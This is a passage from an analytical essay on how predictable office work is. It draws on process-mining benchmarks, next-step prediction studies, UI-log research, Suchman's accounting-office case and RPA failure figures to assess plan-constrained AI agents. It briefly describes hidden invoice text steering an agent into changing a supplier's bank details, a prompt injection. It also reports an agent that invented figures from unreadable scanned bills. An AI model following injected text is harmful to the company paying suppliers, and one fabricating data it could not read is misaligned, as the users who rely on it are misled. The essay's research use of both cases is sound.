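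An agent held to a plan would face a similar conflict. A plan that allowed everything hospital staff did in the log would also allow many sequences they never followed, so it would rule out little. With a tighter plan, the agent would have to stop more often.

The scores probably exaggerate the conflict, though. The benchmark's models describe only the order of steps, but a plan can also set a condition for each branch, such as asking for a correction only if the amounts differ. A model also loses precision for allowing any path missing from the log, although only dangerous paths matter for security. Allowing a harmless fourth blood test lowers the score, and a log of 1,050 cases can't contain every sensible order of treatment.

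The benchmark also tested models on cases not used to build them. The team divided each log into three parts, built a model from two, measured its fitness on the third, and repeated this for each part. For sepsis care, Inductive Miner's fitness fell only from 0.99 to 0.96, and Split Miner's stayed at 0.73. Most sepsis cases follow a path that no other case shares, yet the new cases fit the models almost as well as the old ones. This is good evidence that the variant count overstates how unpredictable the work is.

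A high fitness score is weaker evidence that a plan would have covered those cases, because fitness gives partial credit. A trace with 13 steps that match the model and one that doesn't still scores well, but an agent held to the same model would get stuck at that one step. An average fitness of 0.96 could mean that most cases fit perfectly or that most contain one small departure. The share of cases that fit from beginning to end would be more useful for judging a plan-constrained agent, but the benchmark does not include it.

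### How the work changes over time

Process drift is a change over time in how an organisation does the same work. It can be sudden, as when a new law adds a check, or gradual, as when clerks slowly stop using a form. Most of the figures above were calculated as if the process had stayed the same throughout the log.

The two loan logs allow a rough comparison across several years. *Analyzing Business Process Anomalies Using Autoencoders* (2018) reports that they cover the same process at the same lender before and after it introduced a new workflow system. The share of distinct traces rose from 33% to about 51%, even though the later log is more than twice as large and larger logs usually have lower shares. But the average number of recorded events per application also rose, from 20 to 38. The counts don't show whether the lender's work became more varied or the new system simply recorded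 more of it. Either way, a script that followed the old system's steps exactly would probably have needed rewriting.

Drift can also affect a single case while it is still open. In the first municipality's log, a building permit took 96 days on average, and the longest took more than four years. If an agent fixed its plan on the day an application arrived, the rules could change before the case closed. This matters much less for an invoice that takes a week.

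An agent that writes a new plan for each case is affected less by outdated logs than by outdated instructions, so someone has to update its instructions when the process changes. Those updates don't correct a model built from last year's log, or a script that an employee wrote to match it.

### What the logs leave out

Work done outside the system, like the clerk's phone call about a missing order, may leave no entry in the log. People often do such work because a case is unusual, so the missing entries tend to hide exceptions. The loan log includes tasks for calling customers, but the sequence of steps doesn't show what a customer said or why the call led to a different offer.

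The end of a trace can be hard to interpret too. In 20,755 of the traffic fines, or 14%, the last recorded step is sending the fine. The sequence doesn't show whether the driver ignored the fine, the police dropped it or the log stopped too soon. The 2017 loan log contains applications from the whole of 2016 but no events after 1 February 2017. An application took 22 days on average and up to 169, so some of the later ones were probably unfinished when the log ended. Cutting them short can create variants that would not exist in a complete record. In one of the logs that *Enhancing the Accuracy of Predictors of Activity Sequences of Business Processes* examined, 76% of the cases ended on one of three days, which suggests that someone closed files in bulk some time after the work had finished.

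Missing times cause similar problems. The log entries that Kovács and Jlidi print for a traffic fine are all timestamped midnight, which suggests that the police system recorded only dates. The logged order of steps on the same day may therefore be arbitrary. *An Experimental Comparison of Alternative Techniques for Event-Log Augmentation* notes that the logs for traffic fines, sepsis care and purchasing record when each step ended but not when it began, so they can't show whether two steps overlapped or how long anyone spent on an exception.

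A larger gap comes from which work gets logged. *An Experimental Comparison* cites the difficulty of getting data as one of the most serious obstacles in process mining, for companies as well as researchers. Most existing logs come from organisations with a system that numbers each item and moves it through named stages. Organisations are more likely to buy or build such a system for work they already consider repetitive. The benchmark also left out two public logs because they did not explicitly capture a business process.

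Much computer work has no case number. Someone may spend a morning comparing suppliers, tidying a spreadsheet and answering email on a dozen subjects. No system records where one task ends and the next begins, so nobody can count the variants. Such work is probably less regular than processing invoices or fines, and it makes up a good part of what people might ask a general office agent to do.

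## How well the next step can be predicted

Researchers also use event logs to test how well the next step in a case can be predicted. They typically train a model on about 80% of the cases and keep the rest for testing. For each test, they give the model a prefix (the steps so far in a case) and compare the next step it predicts with the one in the log. An invoice recorded as "enter, find order, compare, approve, pay" provides four tests, or five if the model also has to predict that the case ends after payment. Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct.

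The model gets the true history every time, even if its previous guess was wrong, which is an advantage that a planner doesn't have.

### Counting against language models

Weytjens and Weber ran this experiment on seven logs. Two record loan applications, and the other five record building permits, purchasing, travel permits, prepaid travel costs and requests for payment. Their largest models were language models from the GPT-2 and Qwen-3 families, with up to 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). They also trained much smaller networks from scratch, some with fewer than 100,000 parameters.

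The baseline uses only the current step and predicts whatever followed it most often in the training cases. If "approve" usually came after "compare", it predicts "approve" after every "compare". The other models used the whole prefix, along with who did each step, how much time had passed and, for loans, the amount.

On average, the language models beat the baseline only on the two loan logs. Neither larger models nor earlier training on ordinary text gave consistently better results. The baseline took a second or two to run, while some of the Qwen-3 models took more than four hours. None of the earlier prediction papers that Weytjens and Weber cite included such a simple baseline, so some of the field's apparent progress may come from comparing complicated models only with each other.

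These results are a poor guide to what a current language model could do if it could read the invoice. Weytjens and Weber replaced the layers that take in and produce words, so each model received "approve" as an arbitrary code, and none of the models had any documents to read. But a planner for a plan-constrained agent can't read the invoice either, so the lack of documents is fairly realistic for planning.

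A model can also have high accuracy while failing to predict rare steps, which matter to anyone looking for exceptions. Suppose clerks approve 950 of 1,000 invoices and query the other 50. A model that always answers "approve" is 95% accurate and never predicts a query. Weytjens and Weber therefore also report macro-F1, a score that gives every kind of step equal weight, however rare. On the purchasing log, the models had high accuracy but very low macro-F1, because they learned to predict only the common steps.

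### Accuracy on different logs

*Promoting Simple Agents* (Bollig, Függer and colleagues, 2026) compared a counting model that uses the last four steps with several neural networks. The most accurate was an LSTM, a network that processes a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running memory. An older benchmark, *Deep Learning for Predictive Business Process Monitoring* (Rama-Maneiro, Vidal and Lama, 2020), tested ten neural-network methods on data that included three of the same logs.

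| Log | Counting, last four steps | LSTM | Best method in the 2020 benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis care | 62% | 65% | 64% |
| IT incidents, 2013 | 73% | 74% | 75% |
| Farm subsidies, 2018 | 72% | 82% | Not tested |
| Loan applications, 2012 | 85% | 86% | 87% |
| Loan applications, 2017 | 87% | 88% | Not tested |

Counting comes within three percentage points of the LSTM on every log except the farm-subsidy log, where cases average 57 steps and early steps apparently still affect much later ones. On the loan logs, the gap is about one point. The language models' advantage on those logs in Weytjens and Weber's experiment may therefore come largely from using several previous steps, since the baseline used only the latest one.

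The 2020 scores are also within about a point of the 2026 ones, although the two teams divided the logs differently. Across the twelve logs in the 2020 benchmark, the best method's accuracy ranged from 64% to 89%. The gap between methods could be far wider. On a log from NASA, one was right 13% of the time and another 89%, so a low score may reflect a bad model rather than unpredictable work.

The highest score was on the NASA log, which records software running rather than people working, even though nearly every case in it followed its own variant. The best score was lower, at 81%, on a version of the 2012 loan log that records only the stages of an application and has just 17 variants. Many of those stages depend on the lender's decisions, which aren't evident from the earlier steps. A plan with 17 paths would still cover all of those applications.

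The number of kinds of step in a log matters too. The building permit log on which all of Weytjens and Weber's models failed has 324. The 2020 benchmark includes a log of environmental permits with only 27, and the best method was right 87% of the time on it. Permit work may therefore be much easier to predict when the log divides it into fewer kinds of step.

### Repeated prefixes and the ceiling on accuracy

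Abb, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2023), in *A Discussion on Generalization in Next-Activity Prediction*, examined five logs commonly used in these experiments. In each, more than 80% of the prefixes (the steps so far in a case) in the test cases also occurred in the training cases, and in a help-desk log almost all of them did. They built a baseline that predicts the most common next step for a given prefix, or uses only the last step if the prefix is new. It was as accurate as a modern neural network on some logs and within a few percentage points on the others.

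This repetition makes it hard to tell whether a model has learned the process or memorised it. It matters less for judging how routine the work is, since most new invoices will also begin like earlier ones. But a high average score is little evidence of how well the model handles the invoices that don't.

Pfeiffer, Abb and colleagues (2025) tested that directly in *Learning from the Data to Predict the Process*. They trained two networks on the earlier half of each loan log and tested them on the later half, first on all prefixes and then only on prefixes that had not occurred in training.

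| Log | Network | All prefixes | New prefixes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan applications, 2012 | LSTM | 85% | 81% |
| Loan applications, 2012 | Network designed to use other recorded details | 83% | 72% |
| Loan applications, 2017 | LSTM | 87% | 81% |
| Loan applications, 2017 | Network designed to use other recorded details | 91% | 83% |

The networks scored lower on histories they had never seen, but were still right at least 72% of the time. Much of what makes a case new therefore doesn't make its next step harder to predict. In a simulated process where a group of steps could come in any order, both networks always correctly predicted what came after the group, even for orders missing from the training data.

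Unfamiliar steps reduced accuracy much more. In another simulation, the team replaced two steps in each test case with steps that the networks had not been trained on. The LSTM's accuracy fell from 89% to 75%, and the other network's fell from almost 100% to 56%. Encountering an unexpected screen is more like the conditions in this second simulation than those in the first.

Even a perfect model could not reach 100% accuracy on most logs, because the same prefix can continue in different ways. Suppose ten invoices begin "enter, find order, compare", after which clerks approve seven and query three. A model that sees only those steps must make the same prediction for all ten, so it can be right about seven at most. To calculate this ceiling for a whole log, Abb and colleagues count the cases that continue in the most common way after each prefix in the test set, then divide the total by the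 number of predictions tested.

For the help-desk log, Pfeiffer and colleagues found an accuracy ceiling below 80%, even though almost every prefix had appeared in training. The best method in the 2020 benchmark still scored 84% on it, probably because Rama-Maneiro and colleagues added an end-of-case step to every trace. The average help-desk case has 4.7 steps, so one extra prediction per case, if always correct, would raise a score just under 80% to about 84%.

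The ceiling can be too high, because prefixes that occur only once in the test set count as perfectly predictable, as they do in next-step entropy. It also applies only to models given just the order of steps. A clerk who can see that the amounts differ knows that a query comes next, and a model given both amounts could learn to predict it.

### From one step to a whole case

Small error rates add up over a long case. With 85% accuracy per step and independent errors, the chance of guessing ten steps in a row is:

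0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.20, or 20%

The same reasoning applies to a plan that covers almost everything. If each step has a 1% chance of bringing a surprise that the plan does not allow for, the chance of at least one in a run of 20 steps is:

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18, or 18%

The 1% surprise rate is only an illustration, and its effect depends on what counts as a step. If each invoice takes five business steps, about 5% of invoices would involve at least one surprise. If the 1% applied instead to each of a hundred clicks, about 63% would.

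Real steps differ in difficulty, and their errors are not independent. If the same steps are hard in every case, the chance of predicting a whole case is lower than the simple calculation suggests. Suppose seven of the ten steps are certain and the other three are coin flips. The average accuracy is still 85%, but the chance of getting all ten right is only 12.5%.

The chance of predicting a whole case correctly is higher if the difficulty is concentrated in particular cases. Suppose a model predicts 99% of the steps correctly in half the cases and 71% in the other half. Its average is again 85%, but it will predict every step correctly in about 47% of the cases, nearly all of them from the easy half.

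Both patterns occur in office work. The loan logs suggest that the second is important, since the unusual applications had far more steps than the ordinary ones. Each step counts equally toward the average accuracy, so long, irregular applications lower it out of proportion to their number. For such a log, multiplying the average accuracy by itself probably makes the ordinary cases look harder to predict than they are.

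For surprises, the simple calculation is close to the worst case. A 1% rate over 20 steps means an average of 0.2 surprises per run, so at most 20% of runs contain one. That share falls if surprises cluster in the same runs. If they all occur in a tenth of the runs, at a rate of 10% per step, only about 9% of runs contain one. Some clustering is likely, because an invoice with no purchase order probably has a higher chance of other problems. But even at 9%, a company that processes 10,000 invoices a year would have about 900 that its plan doesn't cover.

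Predicting all the remaining steps of a case is harder than predicting the next one, because the model has to build on its own guesses. Rama-Maneiro and colleagues found that a model that always picks the most likely step can keep repeating the same few steps and may never predict the end of the case, so researchers have to set a maximum length. Choosing steps at random, in proportion to their predicted probabilities, worked better on complex logs with long cases. A written plan can avoid the repetition problem by expressing repeated steps as a loop.

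Requiring an exact match is also a harsh test when the steps are small. *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (2026) gives an example of a person switching between a cricket match and a dashboard of charts. Four of the first six predicted actions were right, and the other two were wrong only in detail, such as which part of the video page the person clicked. The prediction scored 0.72 for similarity but would have failed a test that required the exact sequence.

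### Listing what could follow

A plan with branches needs a list of the acceptable next steps, and a model can produce that list well even if it scores badly at guessing the actual next step.

Pfeiffer and colleagues give the example of two steps, D and E, that can come in either order. In training, D comes next 450 times and E 500 times, so a model learns to give them almost equal probabilities. If it must predict just one, it predicts E and is right 53% of the time. Later, D still comes next 450 times but E only 250 times, and the same model is right only 36% of the time. A plan that allowed either order would have worked equally well throughout.

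Their simulations show that networks can learn such lists of possible next steps. In one simulation, five steps came in random order, and the LSTM guessed the next step correctly only 53% of the time. But after one of the five had happened, it divided 99% of the probability among the other four.

People who use predictions may want several options instead of one. In *Leveraging Taxonomy Similarity for Next Activity Prediction in Patient Treatment* (2025), medical experts preferred a system that would propose three to five possible next steps, because they worried that a single suggestion could bias the staff's decisions.

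Conformal prediction can turn a model's probabilities into a list of possible next steps with a known error rate. An analyst takes past cases that the model was not trained on and notes the probability it gave to each step that followed. Suppose 95% of those steps had a probability of at least 4%. For a new invoice, the analyst then lists every step with a probability of at least 4%. If the model gives approval 70%, a request for a correction 25%, a call to purchasing 4% and cancellation 1%, the list contains the first three. As long as new cases resemble the old ones, the true next step will be on the list about 95% of the time. *Learning When to Treat Business Processes* (Bozorgi et al., 2023) used the method for a different task, helping to decide when to intervene in a case.

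The 95% is an average, so it can hide poor results on unusual cases. If 5% of invoices are unusual, the list could be right for 99% of the ordinary ones and only 19% of the unusual ones and still reach 95% overall. Low confidence is not a reliable warning either. In *Uncertainty in Predictive Process Monitoring*, Portolani linked confident but wrong predictions to uncommon data or to sequences missing from the training set.

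Even if the list for each step is reliable, a plan for a whole case may not be. If the lists omit the true next step 1% of the time, up to a fifth of 20-step runs will reach a step that isn't listed. A list based on past behaviour can also include steps that a plan should forbid, such as paying before approval, if clerks have often done that. It will leave out sensible responses to new problems, which a planner who understands the work might have included.

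## What watching people at their computers shows

Event logs leave out most of what someone does between one business step and the next. To see this work, some researchers record every click and keystroke in a UI log and use a program to search for repetition. Others go into an office and watch how people finish a difficult case.

### Finding routines in a stream of clicks

*Discovering Executable Routine Specifications From User Interaction Logs* (Leno, Augusto and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that searches a UI log for routines a company could turn into a robot's script. In the paper's worked example, an employee copies students' details from a spreadsheet into a web form. The first student takes 24 recorded actions and the second takes 25, in a different order. The employee enters the name first for one student and the date first for the other. The employee also makes slips, such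 as copying the wrong student's country and then the right one.

The program starts by deleting actions that had no lasting effect, such as selecting a cell, copying something without pasting it, or typing an entry and then overwriting it. That leaves 15 actions for each student. It also ignores the values, so copying "Albert Rauf" and copying "Audrey Backer" both count as copying a name from column A.

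A recording has no case numbers, so the program must find where the work on one student ends and the work on the next begins. It draws a graph of which action follows which. After clicking "Submit", the employee clicks "New Record" again, which closes a loop in the graph, and the program cuts the recording at that point. It then searches the segments for actions that recur in the same order, even if other actions come in between. In the tests, a sequence had to appear in at least 10% of the segments.

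A robot can't always perform a sequence that recurs. Leno and colleagues give the example of a worker who fills in the same form 100 times with details heard over the phone. The program therefore checks whether it could compute each entry from data that appeared earlier in the recording. The date in the form may be the date in the spreadsheet with hyphens instead of slashes, or a student's status as "domestic" or "international" may depend on the country. In the paper's student example, the rule for status is a list of five countries, so a student from a sixth would be an exception, although an employee would probably know what to enter.

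Finally, the program merges routines that move the same data in different orders. This removes some of the harmless variety that makes variant counts so high.

Leno and colleagues measure coverage as the share of recorded actions, rather than cases, that belong to a routine the program found. In nine artificial logs, coverage ranged from 84% to 100%. Every action in those logs belonged to some routine, so the program missed only paths too rare for it to pick up. One of the researchers also recorded two clerical tasks 50 times each, following strict guidelines, and the program's routines covered 92% and 90% of the actions.

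The team also had two recordings of University of Melbourne employees processing scholarship applications in their usual way. In one, with 693 actions, the program found five routines. One adds an application to the student's record, and another lodges a ticket when an application looks like a duplicate. In the other three, the employee did the same work in a different order or overlapped two pieces of it. The employee confirmed that the routines were correct. In the other recording, with 509 actions, the program found no correct routine, because the employee kept switching between worksheets to look at them.

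Neither recording has a coverage figure, so nobody knows how much of the scholarship work was routine. The failure on the second recording is only weak evidence that the work was irregular, because both employees were doing the same task and a plan doesn't need a branch for glancing at another worksheet.

Interruptions cause similar trouble. *Identifying Candidate Routines for Robotic Process Automation From Unsegmented UI Logs* (2020), an earlier version of the work, interleaved the two scripted tasks, as if someone were doing both at once. The program found only 50 of the 100 segments because it joined each piece of one task to a piece of the other. Someone who answers email while processing invoices would produce a similar mixture. An agent has an easier job than this program because it starts from a request for a particular task.

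Leno and colleagues published all their logs except the two from the university, which contain sensitive information. A recording of someone's working day is likely to show customers' details and private messages, so it is much harder to share than an artificial or staged log.

### How alike two people's work is

Researchers who assign the tasks avoid much of the privacy problem and can compare several people doing the same thing. For *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) hired 48 freelancers, three for each of 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, administration, writing and design. Four AI agents did the same tasks. The people's recordings averaged about 5,800 raw actions, or 981 after the team merged consecutive keystrokes and scrolls. The agents' recordings averaged about 34, partly because an agent can write a whole file in one action.

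To make the recordings comparable, the team turned each one into a workflow, a hierarchy of steps, each with a short description of its goal. Software cut each recording wherever the screen changed sharply. A language model then merged neighbouring pieces, named their goals, and grouped small steps into larger ones. It also matched the steps of one workflow with those of another, and the team corrected its matches by hand.

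The score is the share of the two workers' combined steps that have a match. If one person has five main steps and the other has six, and four of each person's steps match, the score is 8/11, or 73%.

| Who is compared | Level of detail | Steps that match |
|---|---|---|
| Two people working without AI | Main steps | 84.0% |
| All pairs of an agent and a person | Main steps | 74.6% |
| Agents that reached the end, and people working without AI | Main steps | About 84% |
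| Agents, and people who used programs | One level finer | 34.9% |
| Agents, and people who did not use programs | One level finer | 7.1% |

The paper's headline figure for agents and people is 83.0%. This is well above the average for all pairs, so it apparently excludes agents that got stuck and people who relied on AI. Matching steps came in the same order 99.8% of the time.

Agents and people agreed most on tasks with a fairly fixed procedure. Agents matched people on 90% of the main steps in engineering and 88% in administrative work, but only 72% in design. The design figure was not reliably above the 50% that Wang and colleagues treat as chance.

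Within the main steps, agents and people had much less in common, mainly because they used different tools. The agents wrote programs for almost everything, including slides and logos, while many people worked in Excel or PowerPoint. Using AI could also change a person's main steps. People who gave the whole task to an AI tool matched independent workers on only 40.3% of steps, because they spent their time reviewing and debugging its work. But judging by the percentages, only about three of the 48 people delegated the whole task.

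### The level at which a plan can be fixed

Even if the main steps of computer work are predictable, these results don't show that the details are unpredictable. If a clerk always types invoice totals into a spreadsheet by hand and an agent always extracts them with the same script, their detailed steps will hardly match, yet either could have written their own steps down in advance. At the finer level, Wang and colleagues compared only agents with people. For planning, it would be more useful to know how well two people with the same tools match, or two runs of the same agent.

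The low figures suggest that recordings of people clicking are a poor template for an agent that works by writing programs. They also show how much a plan leaves open if it fixes only the main steps. The step "Enter the invoice in the accounting program" is easy to foresee, but it doesn't specify which records the agent may change. If the plan allows any action within that step, hidden text on the invoice could still get the agent to change the supplier's bank details. A secure plan therefore has to name the permitted actions, which is easier when the agent can call a function for recording invoices than when it has to click through screens.

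Even the agreement on main steps is probably higher than it would be in an ordinary office. Everyone received the same instructions and files. The instructions for one data task were to clean, analyse and visualise the data and then make slides and a script, so two people who followed them would have the same main steps in the same order. The team also left out communication and decision-making, because it was studying agents that work alone. One task was matching invoices, but a self-contained exercise has no real supplier who may take a week to reply.

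The model's labels can also hide differences. The model decided whether to merge two neighbouring pieces of a recording based only on whether both screens showed the same software, so half an hour of varied work in a spreadsheet could become one step. A match could also pair several of one worker's steps with a single step of the other's.

More seriously, the labels often repeated the task's instructions instead of describing what had happened. One agent couldn't read a set of scanned bills, so it invented the figures and put them in a spreadsheet. Wang and colleagues found that in such cases the label could still describe extracting data from the receipts, so the step would match that of a person who had actually read them.

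The agents in the study ran on models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which are now well out of date, so their failures are a poor guide to current agents. The comparison between people does not have this problem, and it supports the fairly modest conclusion that skilled people given the same clear request go through similar stages.

### An invoice with a missing page

*Office Procedure as Practical Action* (Suchman, 1983) studied people doing their actual jobs rather than test tasks. In 1979, Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, recorded and transcribed conversations in the accounting office of a large corporation. The office had a clear procedure. Staff matched each invoice with the purchase order and delivery record, checked the details, paid, and filed the papers together.

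In the case Suchman describes, a supplier sent a reminder that the invoice for items 6 and 7 of an eight-item order was overdue. The purchase order was missing. The delivery record showed that all eight items had arrived, but the file of paid invoices covered only items 3 and 8. Six items therefore seemed unpaid, yet the supplier asked for payment for only two and said this would complete the order.

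A clerk and her supervisor searched the files together. Eventually the clerk noticed that the paid invoice for item 8 was page 2 of a longer invoice. The tax was $117, too much for item 8 alone. Page 1 must have listed items 1, 2, 4 and 5, so the office had already paid for them. The supervisor told the clerk to phone the supplier, offer payment for items 6 and 7, and ask for a copy of page 1.

Suchman observed that the office paid in such cases as if the file were complete and added the missing papers afterwards. The search left no entry, so an event log of this order could look entirely normal. Part of the clerks' job was to produce a file that an auditor could read as an orderly purchase. Suchman argues that people create an orderly record through such work, and that the record doesn't prove they followed a fixed series of steps. This is a good reason to distrust the regularity of any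 log that staff help to write.

It is less clear that no plan could have handled the case. A planner is unlikely to have written a branch for an invoice missing its first page, but a general branch could have asked the supplier for copies of every invoice on the order whenever the records disagreed. This would probably have settled the matter, though more slowly. The agent would then have had to check the copies against the company's own delivery and payment records, because the supplier's claim was in doubt. Software that stores complete invoices with their purchase orders would also have prevented much of the search.

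### Plans as resources

Suchman took the argument further in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985). Nobody can settle in advance what instructions will mean in every situation, because situations are open-ended. People therefore use a plan to help work out what to do, but it doesn't control each action.

The evidence for *Plans and Situated Actions* came from videotapes of people using a photocopier for the first time. The copier had an expert system, a program that applies written rules, to help them. It guessed a user's plan from the few actions it could detect, then used that guess to interpret the user's later actions. Suchman explains in Women of IxD's *Challenging the Assumptions of Technology as an Automator* that the system could detect too little of what people were doing to follow them. Suchman describes a plan as "something you refer to along the way".

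Fikes and Henderson (1980), two computer scientists at the same research centre, had similarly argued that carrying out an office procedure differs in kind from running a program, because it often requires people to plan and solve problems on the spot.

Some of the copier's problems arose because it could detect so little, and a current agent that reads the whole screen can detect much more. A reactive agent can use a plan roughly as Suchman describes, following it while it fits and departing from it when it doesn't. A plan-constrained agent is designed not to depart from its plan.

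One case can't establish Suchman's conclusion that full automation of office procedures was neither possible nor desirable. The case shows that a written procedure left a lot for people to work out, but not how often this happened or how many invoices went through without trouble. Rouncefield (1995) points out that critiques of this kind are not arguments against all office automation.

### How often a computerised process needed people

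Strong and Miller (1995) give rates in *Exceptions and Exception Handling in Computerized Information Processes*. They studied how a large American electronics manufacturer prepared customers' orders for its factories. Software did most of the processing, but about 100 employees checked the orders and dealt with problems. The company received roughly 100,000 orders a year, so each employee handled about 1,000, or around four per working day.

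Strong and Miller interviewed six people who knew the process well, watched the work for eight days and coded 602 activities. They also had reports on about 1,000 orders. They defined an exception as a case the software couldn't process correctly without a person, and found eight major kinds. The table shows four of the more common ones, with a judgment of what a plan would need to cover each.

| Exception | How often | What people did | What a plan would need |
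|---|---|---|---|
| Software set only the month of production | Every order | Chose a week | A step that chooses a week |
| Software assigned parts to the wrong factory | 25–50% of orders | Checked a diagram of the product and changed the factory | The company's current rules |
| Order listed the wrong components, or left some out | 10% | Asked the salesperson, who might ask the customer | A branch for asking, and ways to use the answer |
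| Salesperson asked for priority | Company limit of 10% | Judged the customer, the order's value and the salesperson's record | Criteria that nobody had written down |

Three other kinds of exception each affected only 1% or 2% of orders, but that was 1,000 or 2,000 orders a year. Customers and salespeople could also change an order at any time, even after production had started.

The rate of exceptions was 100%, but only because of the choice of week. One step counted as an exception because the software didn't do it, though it was a normal part of every order. A planner who had spent a morning in the office would have included it. The software's wrong choices of factory were nearly as easy to foresee, because it ignored the rule that parts for the same cabinet have to come from the same factory. Staff knew its usual mistakes so well that they could check an order quickly.

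Other exceptions took longer because only someone else knew the answer. If a component didn't fit the product, it might be a spare part, a mistake by the salesperson or an error by the software. The question could pass from a technician to an order processor, then to the salesperson and the customer. Exception handling accounted directly for about a quarter of the long processing times, which could run to several weeks.

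People missed problems in about 8% of orders, or 8,000 a year, which came to light in the factory or at the customer's site. Escalation therefore doesn't guarantee a correct result, and the fair comparison for an agent is a clerk who sometimes misses problems.

### Normal work or bad design

Managers often see exceptions as defects that a better system would eliminate, while many researchers who study offices see them as a normal part of flexible work. Strong and Miller describe both views and find some support for each in their data.

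The frequency of exceptions supports the defect view. The two most common exceptions came from software that no longer matched the company. The program that assigned factories was right when it was new, but the company had since opened some plants and merged others. Updating the program meant restructuring its code and database, and until then people corrected its output by hand. The company was already developing replacements, including an expert system that chose the right factories for about 98% of orders for mid-range products.

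Even if both programs had been fixed, at least a tenth of orders would still have needed a person, because component problems alone affected that many. Strong and Miller attribute many of the remaining exceptions to conflicting goals. Sales staff had targets, so they submitted orders before the customer had settled the details. The factories were supposed to refuse incomplete orders, but readily started on them when they had no backlog.

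The software enforced the official rules. It was designed for orders that were complete and handled in order of arrival, and it blocked late changes. Customers could still change their minds, since they could always refuse a delivery, but changes took more work because staff had to resubmit some revised orders as if they were new.

This was arguably also a design fault, since the software could have allowed incomplete orders from the start, and the company later added a code for marking them. But better software would not have removed the disagreement between sales and manufacturing about which orders deserved special treatment. An agent whose plan follows only the official procedure would likewise stop at orders that the company wants to accept in practice.

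The company introduced an expert system that handled only 80% of orders for large, complex products. Managers were unhappy, but the developers and order processors seem to have decided that having people handle the rare, complicated orders would cost less than writing rules for them. Language models have probably changed that calculation because they can write a branch in seconds, but someone still has to know the rule and check that the branch applies it properly.

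The evidence suggests that most individual exceptions can be fixed, but that new ones will normally keep appearing. A company can correct the rule for cabinets, but then it will open another factory or change its products. How many exceptions remain depends on whether it updates its software as quickly as its business changes. Strong and Miller studied only one firm, more than thirty years ago, so their percentages are not a forecast for current offices.

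### Expected and unexpected exceptions

For someone writing a plan, it matters more whether anyone foresaw the exception. Researchers who design workflow software, which passes cases from one step to the next, call an exception expected if the designer knows it can happen, even without knowing when. They call it unexpected if nobody has provided for it. A designer can prepare for an expected exception with another way to do the step, an extra step before the case continues, or a rule for stopping the case.

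All of Strong and Miller's major exceptions were expected in this sense. Staff had regular ways of detecting and handling them, and the researchers deliberately looked for exceptions of that kind, setting aside rare, random events such as fires. The high rates they report therefore measure how often the software needed help, not how often something happened that no informed person would have foreseen. Suchman's missing page is closer to an unexpected exception, but it is a single example chosen for study, so it gives no rate.

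Whether an exception is expected also depends on who is planning. Official policy was to treat all customers equally, but experienced order processors kept an unwritten list of customers important enough for priority. New staff had to ask around. Experts processed 1.5 times as many orders as novices, partly because they spent less time looking for this sort of information. A human or AI planner with only the official manual would be surprised by a request for priority that an experienced processor could have described in detail.

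Talking to staff before writing a plan should therefore turn many unexpected exceptions into expected ones. But their knowledge can be out of date. At the electronics company, some people still made special checks on orders from one sales region after its management had changed and the problems had stopped.

Someone writing a plan may expect an exception but not foresee how it will be resolved. It is easy to write the branch "If a component doesn't fit, ask the salesperson." The salesperson may reply that the component is a spare, that the customer wants a different one, or that the customer is reconsidering the whole order and would like to speak to an engineer. A plan can list the first two replies and what to do about them. For the last, it would need either a step for arranging that conversation or a person to take over.

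## What the failures of software robots show

Since at least the mid-2010s, companies have given routine office work to robotic process automation (RPA), software that follows a script written in advance. Its record should show how often such a script meets a case it doesn't cover. But the best-known figures count failed projects, and a project can fail for other reasons.

### How a robot works, and how it stops

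A developer makes a robot by recording a person's clicks and keystrokes or by writing the steps as a program. For an invoice, the robot might copy the number and amount from an email into the accounting program, look up the purchase order, compare the amounts and save. It repeats these steps for every invoice in a queue. Each step has to identify something on the screen, such as a button, by its label, position or name in the page's code.

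Scripts can have branches and fallbacks. *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that downloads mammogram and ultrasound reports from a laboratory's website for a breast specialist in Brazil. It reads patients' names from a spreadsheet, searches for each one, and picks out exams by date and keyword. The site delivers reports in several ways, so the robot has four methods of saving one and tries them in order. It also checks the text of each report, because the titles on the site are unreliable.

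Robots stop mainly because of two kinds of exception. A business exception is a case that breaks a rule about the work, such as an invoice with no purchase order. A system exception, which developers also call an application exception, occurs when a program or screen is not in the state the script was written for. For example, the login may fail, a page may take too long to load, or a notice about a tax code may cover the "Save" button.

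The distinction affects what the robot should do next. *A systematic literature review on Robotic Process Automation security* (2022) recommends that after a business exception, the robot log the problem and go on to the next item in the queue. Moving on often won't help after a system exception, because the robot will encounter the same screen when it processes the next invoice. It may have to restart the program, wait, or call for a person.

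Schulz and colleagues ran their robot on 69 patients, twice, a week apart. Four of the patients, or 6%, had no active registration at the laboratory, so neither the robot nor an AI agent that the team tested on the same patients could find them. A person might have phoned the laboratory, but nobody could have downloaded their reports from the site.

A robot can also make mistakes without stopping. Five of the robot's 147 downloads were files it should not have saved. It had picked the wrong part of the page, or a part that was still loading, and carried on, so a count of exceptions would not have included these errors. After the developers fixed the problem, they saw no more of them.

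### Where the "30 to 50%" comes from

Articles about RPA often say that 30 to 50% of first projects fail. The figure comes from *Get ready for robots*, a 2016 paper by the consultancy EY, which reported seeing "as many as 30 to 50%" of initial projects fail. EY did not say how many projects the figure was based on or what counted as failure. It also said that companies often called it in after a first attempt had failed, so its consultants probably saw a higher failure rate than there was overall.

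EY sells help with RPA, so it had reason both to stress how easily companies go wrong on their own and to defend the technology. It attributed the failures to common mistakes that better planning would avoid.

Other sources soon repeated the figure without its qualifications. In November 2019, a notice for EY's *Five design principles to help build confidence in robotic process automation implementations* (2019) attributed it to "an EY study". *Automation*, from another consultancy, ISG, cites "some studies" for a rate of up to 50%. Kit Cox's *why initial RPA projects fail… & how to succeed* presents it as a prediction by EY. Cox runs Enate, whose software passes cases that robots can't handle to people, so a high failure rate is good for his business. None of these sources adds evidence beyond what EY's consultants remembered in 2016.

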